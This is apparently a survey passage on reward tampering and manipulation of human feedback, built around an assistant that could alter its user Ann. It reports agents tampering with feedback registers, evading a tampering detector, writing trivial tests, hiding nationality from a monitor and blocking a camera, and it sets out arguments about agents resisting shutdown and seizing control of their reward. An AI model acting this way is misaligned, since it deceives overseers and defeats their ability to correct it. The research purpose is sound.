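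The designers would need to know how Ann judges things after M, which is harder than modelling a constant bias. M changes how she acts, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed.

### The reward function that would have been

Everitt and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids specifying a likelihood. The agent optimizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed safe policy, one designed to influence the user as little as possible. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent told to maximize whatever reward function someone will put in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write the reward function itself. If it must instead maximize the one that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent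 on, writing its own gains it nothing. According to Claim 5, if the actual reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for that function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. If the safe policy for Ann's assistant is only to collect her ratings, M is worth 0.2, the rating an undisturbed Ann would give it.

This replaces the likelihood with a causal model. The agent has to work out what Ann would have said under the safe policy, and it can learn this only if the causes of her feedback are learnable, stable and the same whether or not the agent follows that policy. It may also ignore a genuine correction. If Ann raises her rating to 0.8 because of an honest explanation that the safe policy would not have given, the assistant keeps to 0.7. If she changes the rules after seeing the assistant make a mistake, the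 change may not count, because she would not have seen the mistake under the safe policy.

### The price of an answer

Both claims leave the agent with an incentive to obtain information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. In Ann's case, the assistant starts with a 0.1 chance that she likes M. Knowing her taste for certain would raise its expected value from 0.7 to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73, a gain of 0.03 for one decision. Over a thousand similar decisions the gain is 30, and the assistant would question her at length to get it. Her dislike of questioning is part of her preferences and should count against this, but the assistant may not yet know how strong it is.

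An assistant can also learn what Ann wants by limiting what she knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that fully share the human's goals, in worlds where neither side sees everything. It proves that if the human picks whatever has the best immediate result, the assistant may need to hide information from her to learn her preferences. For instance, it might conceal the prices of two wallpapers so that Ann's choice reveals which pattern she likes. This incentive disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she wants.

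### When the agent ignores a valid correction

An agent that treats Ann's instructions as evidence of what she wants can decide that a particular instruction is bad evidence. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that this can be an advantage. For example, a self-driving car should keep control if a child accidentally switches it to manual. They prove that when people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot that infers their preferences with a correct model does better on average than one that always obeys.

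The result depends on the robot having the correct model. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out features the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest including too many features rather than too few, and starting with a trial period in which the robot always obeys while checking how often its own inference would have led it to follow a first order. If it would not have done so nearly always, its model is probably wrong and it should keep obeying. The trial can expose missing features, but it offers little protection if Ann is altered afterwards.

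Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculates the effect of a single programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With probability 0.1, a sign error makes the robot compute 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or more whatever θ is, and shutting down at 0, so no order, including one to shut down, can stop it from taking the risky action. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected result, which outweighs the gains from all the others.

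If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can achieve an expected 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation where someone could shut it down if it can. Carey concludes that earlier theorems about the obedience of value learners don't apply here, because they assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which such a robot does respect shutdown. These include that the robot knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily.

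Everitt and colleagues propose an override for these cases. The agent learns about Θ∗ as before, but plans as if nobody will change the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a process that always outputs the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The override avoids giving the agent an incentive to rig the process only because the agent ignores such modifications when it plans, so the agent also has no reason to keep the override working.

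## Rating one action while taking another: decoupled approval

The designers of a value learner have to specify how Ann's feedback relates to her preferences. Decoupled approval doesn't require this. Ann rates actions, as she did at the start, but the assistant draws the action she rates separately from the action it takes. If the action it takes alters her, her inflated rating goes to the action she is asked about, which may well be a different one.

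The proof that decoupled approval removes the gain from tampering is only a few lines long, but it relies on a strong assumption about how tampering changes the ratings. No training method can work without some assumption of that kind.

### Two worlds with the same ratings

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds a corruption function to the usual Markov decision process. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged wherever the sensor works. This is harder to handle than ordinary noise, which averages out over many observations, because the error is in the same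 direction every time.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for the world it is in. The paper proves that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with one where the true rewards are reversed but the agent's observations are the same.

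Ann's case shows how this works. The assistant observes a rating of 0.7 for working well (W) and 1.0 for altering her (M). Two worlds fit these ratings:

| | True value of W | True value of M | Observed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| M inflates her rating | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 and 1.0 |
| Mirror image | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 and 1.0 |

Each action's true values in the two worlds add up to 1. Choosing W is right in the top row and loses 0.5 in the mirror image, and choosing M does the reverse. The assistant's safest choice is to toss a fair coin, which loses 0.25 on average in either world, half the worst possible loss. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because both worlds would produce the same ones. The robot has the same problem. It may suspect that the reward in the shower is false, but it can't rule out that the shower reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is false.

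The designers therefore have to rule out some kinds of corruption in advance. Everitt and Krakovna's team assume that some states are certainly safe and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. They don't assume that observed rewards are always close to the true ones, since a corrupt state can have a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. They prove that even under these assumptions, an agent that uses Bayes' rule to correct for corruption can do almost as badly as possible. The agent has a better chance if it can learn about a state without being in it, for instance if someone in the kitchen tells the robot what standing in the shower is worth. They call this decoupled reinforcement learning.

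Kumar and colleagues extend the setting from rewards to feedback of any kind. At each step the agent takes an action and sends the person a query. The person's true answer depends on the state and the query, but the answer passes through a corruption function that depends on the next state, which the agent's action has just produced. This matches Ann's case, where the assistant acts before she fills in the form. The corruption function plays much the same role as the likelihood in a value learner. But the designers don't have to commit to one corruption function, because they want a learning method that works for a whole class of them.

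### Drawing the action and the query separately

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a kind of feedback called approval. An ordinary reward describes what has just happened, while approval rates an action's overall desirability, including its long-term consequences. An action that will bring benefits next month should therefore get a high rating today. This lets the agent optimize myopically, picking the action with the highest expected approval now and ignoring all later ratings. Paul Christiano proposed the idea of approval-directed agents in 2014.

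The simpler of their two algorithms is a form of policy gradient learning. The agent has a policy π with adjustable parameters θ, which gives each action a probability in each state. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent observes the current state s.
2. It draws an action a and a query k from its policy, independently of each other.
3. It takes the action a, which leads to a new state s′. The person rates the query k, and the agent receives the possibly corrupted rating d.
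4. It changes its parameters by α × d × ∇ log π(k | s), where α is a small step size. This makes k more likely when the rating is high.

An ordinary approval agent does the same, except that it always asks about the action it takes. In Ann's case, an ordinary agent that takes M asks her to rate M just after altering her. A decoupled agent asks about W or M with the same probabilities whichever action it takes.

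A more obvious safeguard would be for the assistant to describe each action to Ann and wait for her rating before acting, so that taking an action could never influence its own rating. Uesato and his co-authors consider this impractical because a person would have to answer before every step. Decoupling is meant to give similar protection while letting the person answer later.

### Why an offset cancels

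The proof assumes what Uesato and colleagues call additive, query-independent corruption. The observed rating must equal the true rating plus an offset c, which can depend on the state the agent has reached but not on the query. For example, a button might add a fixed amount to every rating.

With δ(s, k) for the true approval of k, the expected update, leaving out the step size, is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

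The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action, and the agent drew the query independently of the action. The second factor is Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s), which equals Σ ∇π(k | s), the total change in all the probabilities. This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The offset therefore drops out, and the expected update is the one the agent would get if corruption were impossible.

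Let p be the probability that Ann's assistant chooses M, and suppose that choosing M adds 0.8 to every rating she gives. (Her form must then accept scores above 1.) With a standard way of adjusting p, the expected update is proportional to p(1 − p) times a difference, the average rating of M minus the average rating of W. Under decoupled approval, the averages are 0.2 + 0.8p for M and 0.7 + 0.8p for W. The difference is −0.5 whatever p is, so training makes M less likely. Under ordinary approval, the averages are 1.0 for M and 0.7 for W, so training makes M more likely.

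Even if Ann doesn't recognize the tampering and rates each query as she normally would, the assistant gains nothing by causing the offset. But the offset cancels only on average. It still enters each update, so a large offset makes training noisier.

Independence is also easy to lose. The second algorithm uses Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of each action's rating, moves the estimate towards each new rating, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Uesato and colleagues tested it in a tiny world with two actions. The desired action has a true approval of 1, and the corrupting action has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives.

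The agent draws its action and its query independently at each step, but over the whole of training the two are correlated because both follow the current policy. When the policy favours the corrupting action, the agent mostly takes that action and mostly asks about it, so most of the inflated ratings go into its estimate for that action. Dividing each update by the probability of asking that query corrects for this by giving rare queries more weight. In 98 of 100 runs from random starting estimates, the corrected version favoured the desired action at least four-fifths of the time. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval. The agent receives the same feedback with and without the correction, so a designer who checked only the feedback would have missed the problem.

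### Changes that favour the action behind them

If Ann adds 0.8 to every rating, she still prefers W to M by 0.5. So the proof covers only corruption that never changes which of two actions she prefers. Such corruption can represent a better mood or a faulty form, but not a change in her values.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when there are "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the ratings for queries about that same action. The table shows how three kinds of alteration affect a decoupled assistant that chooses M with probability p:

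| What M does to Ann | Average rating of W | Average rating of M | Which one leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.8 to every rating | 0.7 + 0.8p | 0.2 + 0.8p | W, by 0.5 |
| Makes her give everything 1.0 | 0.7 + 0.3p | 0.2 + 0.8p | W, by 0.5(1 − p) |
| Adds 0.8 to ratings of M only | 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.8p | M, once p exceeds 0.625 |

The middle row describes Ann from the original example, who is delighted with whatever the assistant does. This row breaks the assumption, because her rating rises by only 0.3 for W but by 0.8 for M. Decoupling still works, since an altered Ann rates W and M equally and all the useful information comes from her unaltered ratings. W's lead over M shrinks as those ratings become rarer, and it vanishes at p = 1.

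In the bottom row, the outcome depends on how often the assistant chooses M when training starts. If it chooses M less than 62.5% of the time, W has the higher average and training makes M rarer. Above 62.5%, M has the higher average and training makes it more common, until the assistant always alters her. This is still better than ordinary approval, under which M gets 1.0 every time the assistant tries it and training makes it more common from any starting point. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantees might still hold with high probability if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step, but they leave the proof to future work.

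The threshold gives less protection if the change lasts. Suppose that once M has altered Ann she stays altered, and that the assistant can't tell whether this has happened. Her expected rating of M then depends on the chance that the assistant has already altered her. If it chooses M with only 1% probability each day, this chance reaches 1 − 0.99⁹⁸, or about 0.627, after 98 days. From then on M has the higher expected rating, unless training has lowered that daily probability in the meantime.

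A person whose values have changed probably belongs in the bottom row, because such changes affect their opinion of particular things, often most of all what the agent has just been doing. Getting someone hooked on games makes them rate games more highly, but probably not unrelated things such as their tax returns. A user who has taken up smoking on a chatbot's advice rates that advice more highly. An assistant that makes Ann dependent on it has taught her to like being dependent, which is what she disliked about M.

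There is some evidence that software can shift opinions in this way. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which recommendation algorithms significantly influenced how much users said they enjoyed films and jokes. They note that most large studies of recommendation algorithms and political polarization have found fairly mild effects, in both directions.

Decoupling handles honest persuasion more sensibly than some of the other designs. The assistant's truthful explanation raised Ann's rating for good work to 0.8. Her rating rises by the same amount whether or not the query mentions an explanation, so this rise gives the assistant no reason to explain. But if she likes to be told about difficulties, she will rate "work well and explain" higher even on days when the assistant has explained nothing. The assistant will then learn to explain because she approves of explanations.

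### Feedback that the agent can push around

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, the simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. Most simulators deliver reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, feedback passes through registers, which are objects in the same world as the agent. The usual register is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them along one axis encodes a number. The agent can change the number by pushing or throwing a block. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings too.

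In the main task, the agent collects apples in a large room. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent can open by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. An episode counted as tampering if the number in the feedback register ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

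The approval came from a neural network rather than a person. The network had learned the task in a version of the world with secure rewards. It did not account for tampering, so it neither punished nor rewarded pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
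| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards (the ideal) | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the registers and mostly ignored the apples. The ordinary approval agent collected apples until its route took it close to a register, then picked the register up or threw it. It never considered later ratings, so it didn't go looking for registers. The decoupled agent ignored the registers. Even the agent with secure rewards disturbed the registers in 6% of episodes, although it had nothing to gain, so the best decoupled agent did as well as one could expect.

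Most of the improvement came before decoupling. Switching from standard rewards to approval with myopic optimization cut tampering from 78% to 18% or 26%, and decoupling then cut it to 6% or 12%. Each result is an average over two training runs. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for most methods, so the gain from decoupling looks real. The standard agents varied by 20%, so the gap between 78% and 84% means little.

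The detector's failure is more surprising. It was a neural network trained to recognize tampering. The agent lost reward whenever the network flagged possible tampering, and the episode ended if the estimated probability passed 50%. The detector caught every episode in which a standard agent, kept aside for testing, tampered. But an agent trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and nudge each one slightly, and it tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detectors with decoupling, so that the agent at least has no incentive to learn the forms of tampering that a detector misses.

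Decoupling made no clear difference in another task, where the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The experimenters trained the approving network in this task to rate tampering poorly, and every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes. Decoupling made the biggest difference in 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds. The decoupled policy gradient agent reached at least 80% of the approver's return in all of them, while the ordinary policy gradient agent did so in 35%.

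These experiments test the top row of the table on changes to Ann far better than the bottom row. Kumar and colleagues say that a two-block register can shift all later feedback by a constant, but can't permanently raise the feedback for particular actions only. Each register stands for a person and their feedback, but pushing a block changes only the number that the network's output is converted into, not how the network evaluates actions. The registers also have little to do with the apples, and the experimenters sometimes had to move them closer for the agents to discover tampering at all. By contrast, an assistant that talks to Ann all day influences her as part of its normal work. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat REALab as an incomplete test, where failure is a reason for great caution and success is only a start.

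### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

Much of the improvement came from myopic optimization, which *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, studies without decoupling. In its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, the agent maximizes only the immediate reward for its current step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, so all its foresight has to come from the overseer.

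The method targets what *MONA* calls multi-step reward hacking, where an undesired strategy earns a high score only by combining two or more steps that are not enough on their own. Suppose M, altering Ann, takes a day to work. She rates M 0.2 on the first day and rates everything 1.0 after that. Over three days, M earns 0.2 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.2, while working well earns 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so an ordinary reinforcement learner picks M. An agent trained with MONA compares only the first day's ratings, 0.2 for M and 0.7 for working well, so it picks working well.

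If M takes effect before Ann fills in the form, she gives it 1.0 the same day, and MONA doesn't help. The MONA paper says that the method can't solve single-step reward hacking, and that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe its current action will turn out well. Decoupled approval is also myopic, so it gives the same protection as MONA over several steps, and it adds some protection within a single step.

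*MONA* tests the method in three small environments, each with the same feedback for both ways of training:

- In a coding task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a problem and then a program that has to pass them. A rater checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model got lower scores in training but did better on hidden tests.
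- In a loan task, the model summarizes an application and then decides using only its summary. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary. The data are rigged so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. Without using nationality, the best possible average score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded this by describing applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, which the monitor didn't notice. The MONA model stayed at about 0.4.
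- In a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. Ordinary training produced this trick, and MONA didn't.

The coding results come from ten training runs per method and the loan results from five. In Camera Dropbox, MONA also removed the trick from agents that started out always using it, so it does more than stop agents from discovering such tricks.

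These results depend on how the overseer determines approval. In a variation of the loan task, the experimenters gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the score of its decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to sway the frozen copy by putting nationality into the tone of its summary. *MONA* concludes that approval should reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, rather than what happens when someone carries it out.

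The paper lists ways for the overseer to judge a step, roughly from safest to riskiest. In the most cautious version, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In the version used for the main experiments, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without watching it continue. An overseer could also consult better forecasters, such as a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the score would be undeserved. Riskier versions simulate the outcome. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and scores that, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

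MONA's caution can make it miss good actions. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. *MONA* proves that with perfect approval the method finds the best policy, and that with an expert's own estimates it does at least as well as the expert. The paper doesn't prove that the agent will avoid multi-step hacks, since a step that looks good in the short term can happen to set one up.

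Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, asks where approval comes from. The original gridworld experiments computed it from a policy already known to behave as intended. Heath first checked the published data. Ordinary training ended with the camera trick in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA ended with it in none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. He then replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one trained to recognize intended behaviour and the other the trick. The difference between their outputs served as approval. The best run also had no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes.

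This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting only once. Longer training might have produced competent agents, or brought the trick back.

### What Ann has to supply

A decoupled assistant needs no model of Ann, no specification of her values, no date for deciding which of her values count, and no likelihood for her feedback. The design instead assumes that the feedback channel leads to the right person and that her approval is accurate. Uesato and colleagues assume that the person knows the environment well enough that the action they approve of most is the best one in the long run. This was nearly true by construction in their experiments, because the network giving approval had already mastered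 the task.

Ann has no such training. Suppose the assistant describes M to her as a friendly daily check-in, and she doesn't foresee that it will make her dependent. If she rates it 0.75, the assistant learns to do M, although nobody has corrupted anything. Independent queries don't prevent such mistakes, because the unaltered Ann makes them too. Decoupling may even make them more likely, as Uesato and colleagues point out, because the person has to rate actions the agent didn't take and imagine their consequences.

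Showing the rater the results before she rates would make her better informed. Some researchers have proposed showing raters simulated outcomes to keep models from flattering them. *MONA* argues against this for future, more capable systems, because feedback based on outcomes makes multi-step hacks possible again. It favors having people rate in advance and using other methods, such as AI assistance for the rater, to catch individual bad steps.

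The size of the actions matters too. Ann can't usefully rate single keystrokes, so the assistant would have to ask about larger actions such as "renovate the kitchen". But one such action may contain hundreds of conversations with her, and any of those could change her before she fills in the form.

Like a stored reward function, decoupled approval fails if an earlier assistant has made Ann dependent. She then gives M 1.0 whenever anyone asks, so drawing the query independently of the action makes no difference.

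## Whether the designs can do without identifying the person

Decoupled approval works only if the feedback channel connects to Ann. Each of the other designs needs some part of a stored function, a learned model or a likelihood to represent her. Some researchers think a physical connection is enough to make that link, because a form that only Ann fills in carries her judgement to the assistant without anyone having to define her. Others think a capable agent will form its own theory of what the form measures, and the ratings may not lead it to conclude that the form measures Ann's judgement.

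### The easy problem and the hard one

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, split wireheading into an easy and a hard problem in posts from 2017 and 2018. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes the easy problem as a reward maximizer's incentive to take over whatever supplies its reward. Having the agent judge plans by its current utility function solves this problem.

*Embedded Agency* describes the function as a black box, built into the agent, that works out what rewards people would want to give. Even if the box penalizes attempts to modify it, an agent that aims for high output from it will look for a way to take it over. The agent has no such motive if it evaluates each plan with the box as it is now.

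The hard problem appears when the function in the box refers to a human. Suppose it computes how much Ann likes an outcome. Something in the agent's world model then has to count as Ann, and something as her liking the outcome, and the agent may be able to act on both. *Embedded Agency* warns that merely decent object recognition could lead back to wireheading. For example, a mannequin with a painted smile might pass for Ann, and arranging that could be much easier than pleasing her. Even an agent that finds the right person may gain by changing her values. The paper generalizes that "[a]nything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked."

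Demski adds that approval-directed agents avoid the hard problem by putting people in the loop. This leaves open why anyone should trust a learned model of how people evaluate actions, and how such an agent could compete with agents that plan ahead.

In a 2019 discussion of *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Tom Everitt wrote that Demski's easy problem is tampering with the reward function, and the hard problem is tampering with the feedback that trains it. He said that current-reward-function optimization corresponds to the agent that solves the easy problem, and that false sensor readings don't fit Demski's distinction.

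### A channel in place of a description

In the same discussion, a reader objected that Everitt's model labels the actions that affect the agent's goal, whereas in reality they are a messy subset of the actions that affect the world. Everitt replied that the labels only help researchers distinguish the effects they want the agent to use from the ones they don't. The agent needs only query access to the reward function, which lets it submit a predicted state and get back a score. Ann's assistant could do this with a model fitted to her ratings, without anyone having to define Ann.

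Decoupled approval relies even less on identifying the person during training. The update uses a query and a rating, and has no term for Ann. The rating is hers only because the system takes it from a form she fills in. The drawback is that if her husband starts filling in the form, the same update trains the assistant on his approval.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives this side another argument. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, for example, such an agent would rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without the reward. Turner argues that training on rewards need not produce such an agent, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for eating pizza may come to want pizza instead of reward.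 The essay covers model-free policy gradient methods, which don't plan with a learned model of the world. The simpler algorithm for decoupled approval is one of these methods.

These are good arguments about what training requires, but a channel determines only which numbers reach the agent, not what the agent comes to pursue. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* points out that rewarding an agent for following a rule that picks approved actions is indistinguishable from rewarding it for creating environments in which its actions win approval. Many kinds of agent are optimal for any given reward, so the biases of the training method determine which kind the designers get.

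The same post describes an agent, inspired by decoupled approval, that adopts the decision rule its overseer would approve of most. This agent has no direct incentive to tamper, because a rule that overtly manipulates the overseer gets low approval. An agent that picks whatever action will win the most approval does have this incentive. A designer who saw only the rewards could not tell which of the two agents the training had produced.

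### Two readings of the same ratings

Suppose Ann's assistant forms hypotheses about what its ratings measure. Hypothesis A is that they measure Ann's present judgement, and hypothesis B is that they measure whatever the rating record shows.

| | Works well (W) | Alters Ann (M) |
|---|---|---|
| A: Ann's present judgement | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B: whatever the rating record shows | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Every rating so far came from an unaltered Ann, and the record shows what she wrote, so A and B fit all the past data equally well. They differ only on M. If the assistant gives B a probability of p, M is worth 0.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 0.2 + 0.8p, against 0.7 for W. The assistant chooses M if p is above 0.625.

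Since A and B predict honest ratings equally well, more honest ratings don't change p, which depends only on how plausible the assistant found A and B at the start. Some idealized learners halve the prior probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its description. If the assistant is such a learner and B's description is one bit shorter than A's, B starts with 2/3 of the probability, and the assistant alters Ann.

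Mistakes in the record make the problem worse. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes an AI that learns what counts as building a bridge from examples that people have labelled. Its model of the world includes the labelling, so one hypothesis is that building a bridge means whatever people labelled that way in this training set. This hypothesis is always at least as accurate as the intended one, because it also fits the labels that people got wrong.

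Suppose the ratings in Ann's case are yes or no, and one of the first 20 is a slip of the pen. If A allows for slips at a rate of 1 in 20, the probability of these ratings under A is 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.019. Under B the answers are whatever is in the record, so their probability is 1, about 53 times as high. An assistant that started with p at 0.05 would now have p at about 0.74, well above 0.625.

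Adding counterexamples, such as a forged form that the designers mark as bad, works only against a crude version of B, on which the goal is a high number on the form. The designers' mark also goes into the training data, so B can instead refer to the number that the training process finally reads. No counterexample can contradict that version, because, as Demski says, nobody can label an example as both positive and negative.

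Demski suggests letting people judge the hypotheses themselves. For example, Ann could rate imaginary houses in worlds where nobody rates houses. Such a world has no record for B to refer to, so her answers would favour A. But the AI would have to explain its learned model in terms that people understand, which Demski says would raise many problems of its own.

Ratings can't favour A over B, but a real agent may still give B little weight. Children who learn the word "bridge" from examples face the same ambiguity, and they don't conclude that it means "a thing my teacher called a bridge". An AI trained on human writing might start with a similar preference for ordinary meanings.

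*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives reasons to expect training to favor goals of influencing supervisors or their feedback instead. If supervisors sometimes reward answers because of their own false beliefs, an agent that aims to convince them earns more reward than one that aims to tell the truth. Acting directly on the feedback mechanism can also earn a high reward whatever the reward function is, so the goal of doing so may be a simple explanation of the reward data even when nobody has made a mistake.

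### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) builds a general argument on this ambiguity. The paper analyses an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. When people send the agent a large reward because something about the world satisfies them, it may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". The agent then has an incentive to intervene in the provision of its reward.

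Michael Cohen restates and defends the paper's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal (B, in Ann's case).
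4. It can test that hypothesis at a small cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent considers B plausible and tests it. The last two suggest that it can then seize control of its reward and outwit anyone who tries to regain control. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would kill everyone. One commenter followed the argument as far as the intervention, but didn't see how the six assumptions alone led to catastrophe.

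*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the agent to a grizzly bear that humans train with fish. Once the bear understands where the fish come from, it has no reason to keep doing what the trainers want. An AI that expects a chance to tamper later has a reason to preserve itself and hide its intentions until then, and to stop people from switching it off afterwards.

Ann's numbers show how assumptions 3 and 4 work together. Suppose the assistant maximizes the ratings it will receive over its next N tasks, and gives B a probability p of only 0.01. It tries M once to see what happens. If A is right, the trial costs it 0.5, and it goes back to good work. If B is right, it earns an extra 0.3 on this task and every later one. The trial is worthwhile when

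0.3 × p × N > 0.5 × (1 − p),

which for p = 0.01 means more than 165 tasks. When the assistant then receives 1.0, A is refuted as a prediction of its ratings. No trial could refute B, because the record always shows what the record shows.

By contrast, a value learner whose likelihood allows for the alteration expects 1.0 from an altered Ann under both hypotheses, so the trial gives it no evidence for either. Its p stays at 0.01, M is still worth 0.208, and it keeps working well however many tasks remain. This is an advantage of such designs over ordinary reward maximization, but the value learner still has to start with a low p.

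Shortening the horizon protects an ordinary reward maximizer in a similar way. With one task left, the condition above becomes p > 0.625 again. Cohen agrees that short-sightedness casts serious doubt on assumption 4, and that an agent that has stopped learning can't experiment at all. But he expects many developers to want agents that plan for the long term and keep learning. He also describes avoiding assumption 5 by shutting a short-sighted agent and its operator in a box together and ending the episode if anything threatens the seal.

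Whether assumption 3 holds depends on what the agent has seen. Cohen accepts that a program that has only ever played chess would favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning. To consider that reward comes from a physical signal, it would have to imagine a planet, a computer simulating chess and a memory cell that keeps the score. But an agent that does useful work in the economy already has to model the physical world, and many agents will probably start from a pre-trained model of it. Including the physical signal then adds little to the description. Cohen gives a 10% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least three-quarters of advanced agents whose builders ignore his argument, and he calls this figure optimistic.

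Pre-training also supplies the ordinary concept of Ann's judgement, so it makes A simpler to describe too. Cohen's argument shows that a capable agent won't dismiss B, which is enough if the agent can test B on thousands of tasks, but not if it has to guess once.

Turner's essay challenges assumption 1, because an agent that isn't trying to get reward need not wonder where it comes from. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then pursue that, and he sees no reason it would use this strategy only in games. A commenter answers that a monk can understand how rewarding narcotics would feel and still refuse them because they would change what he cares about. By this argument, Ann's assistant could correctly predict a rating of 1.0 after M without B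 having any place in its goal.

Cohen thinks the designs move the problem without solving it. He calls tampering with the reward function a phantom problem for agents that plan with a model, because an agent that knows the function doesn't need to model it as something its actions could change. If the agent doesn't know the function, asking "what is my reward function?" amounts to asking how to get reward from the world, and a possible answer is "someone presses a button in a certain office".

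He is less worried about agents that learn only how good a person thinks each action is. His reason is that such an agent takes the action a person would find most promising, which in his view makes it no safer and no more capable than an agent trained to imitate someone who stops to think before acting.

### Deriving the person from a definition

If neither the channel nor the ratings single out Ann, designers could define mathematically what makes someone the user and have the AI work out who fits the definition. The most developed attempt is Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. It builds on Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, in which each hypothesis covers both the physical world and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries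 out. Kosoy also defines when a program counts as an agent and which utility function it has.

PreDCA uses these tools as follows:

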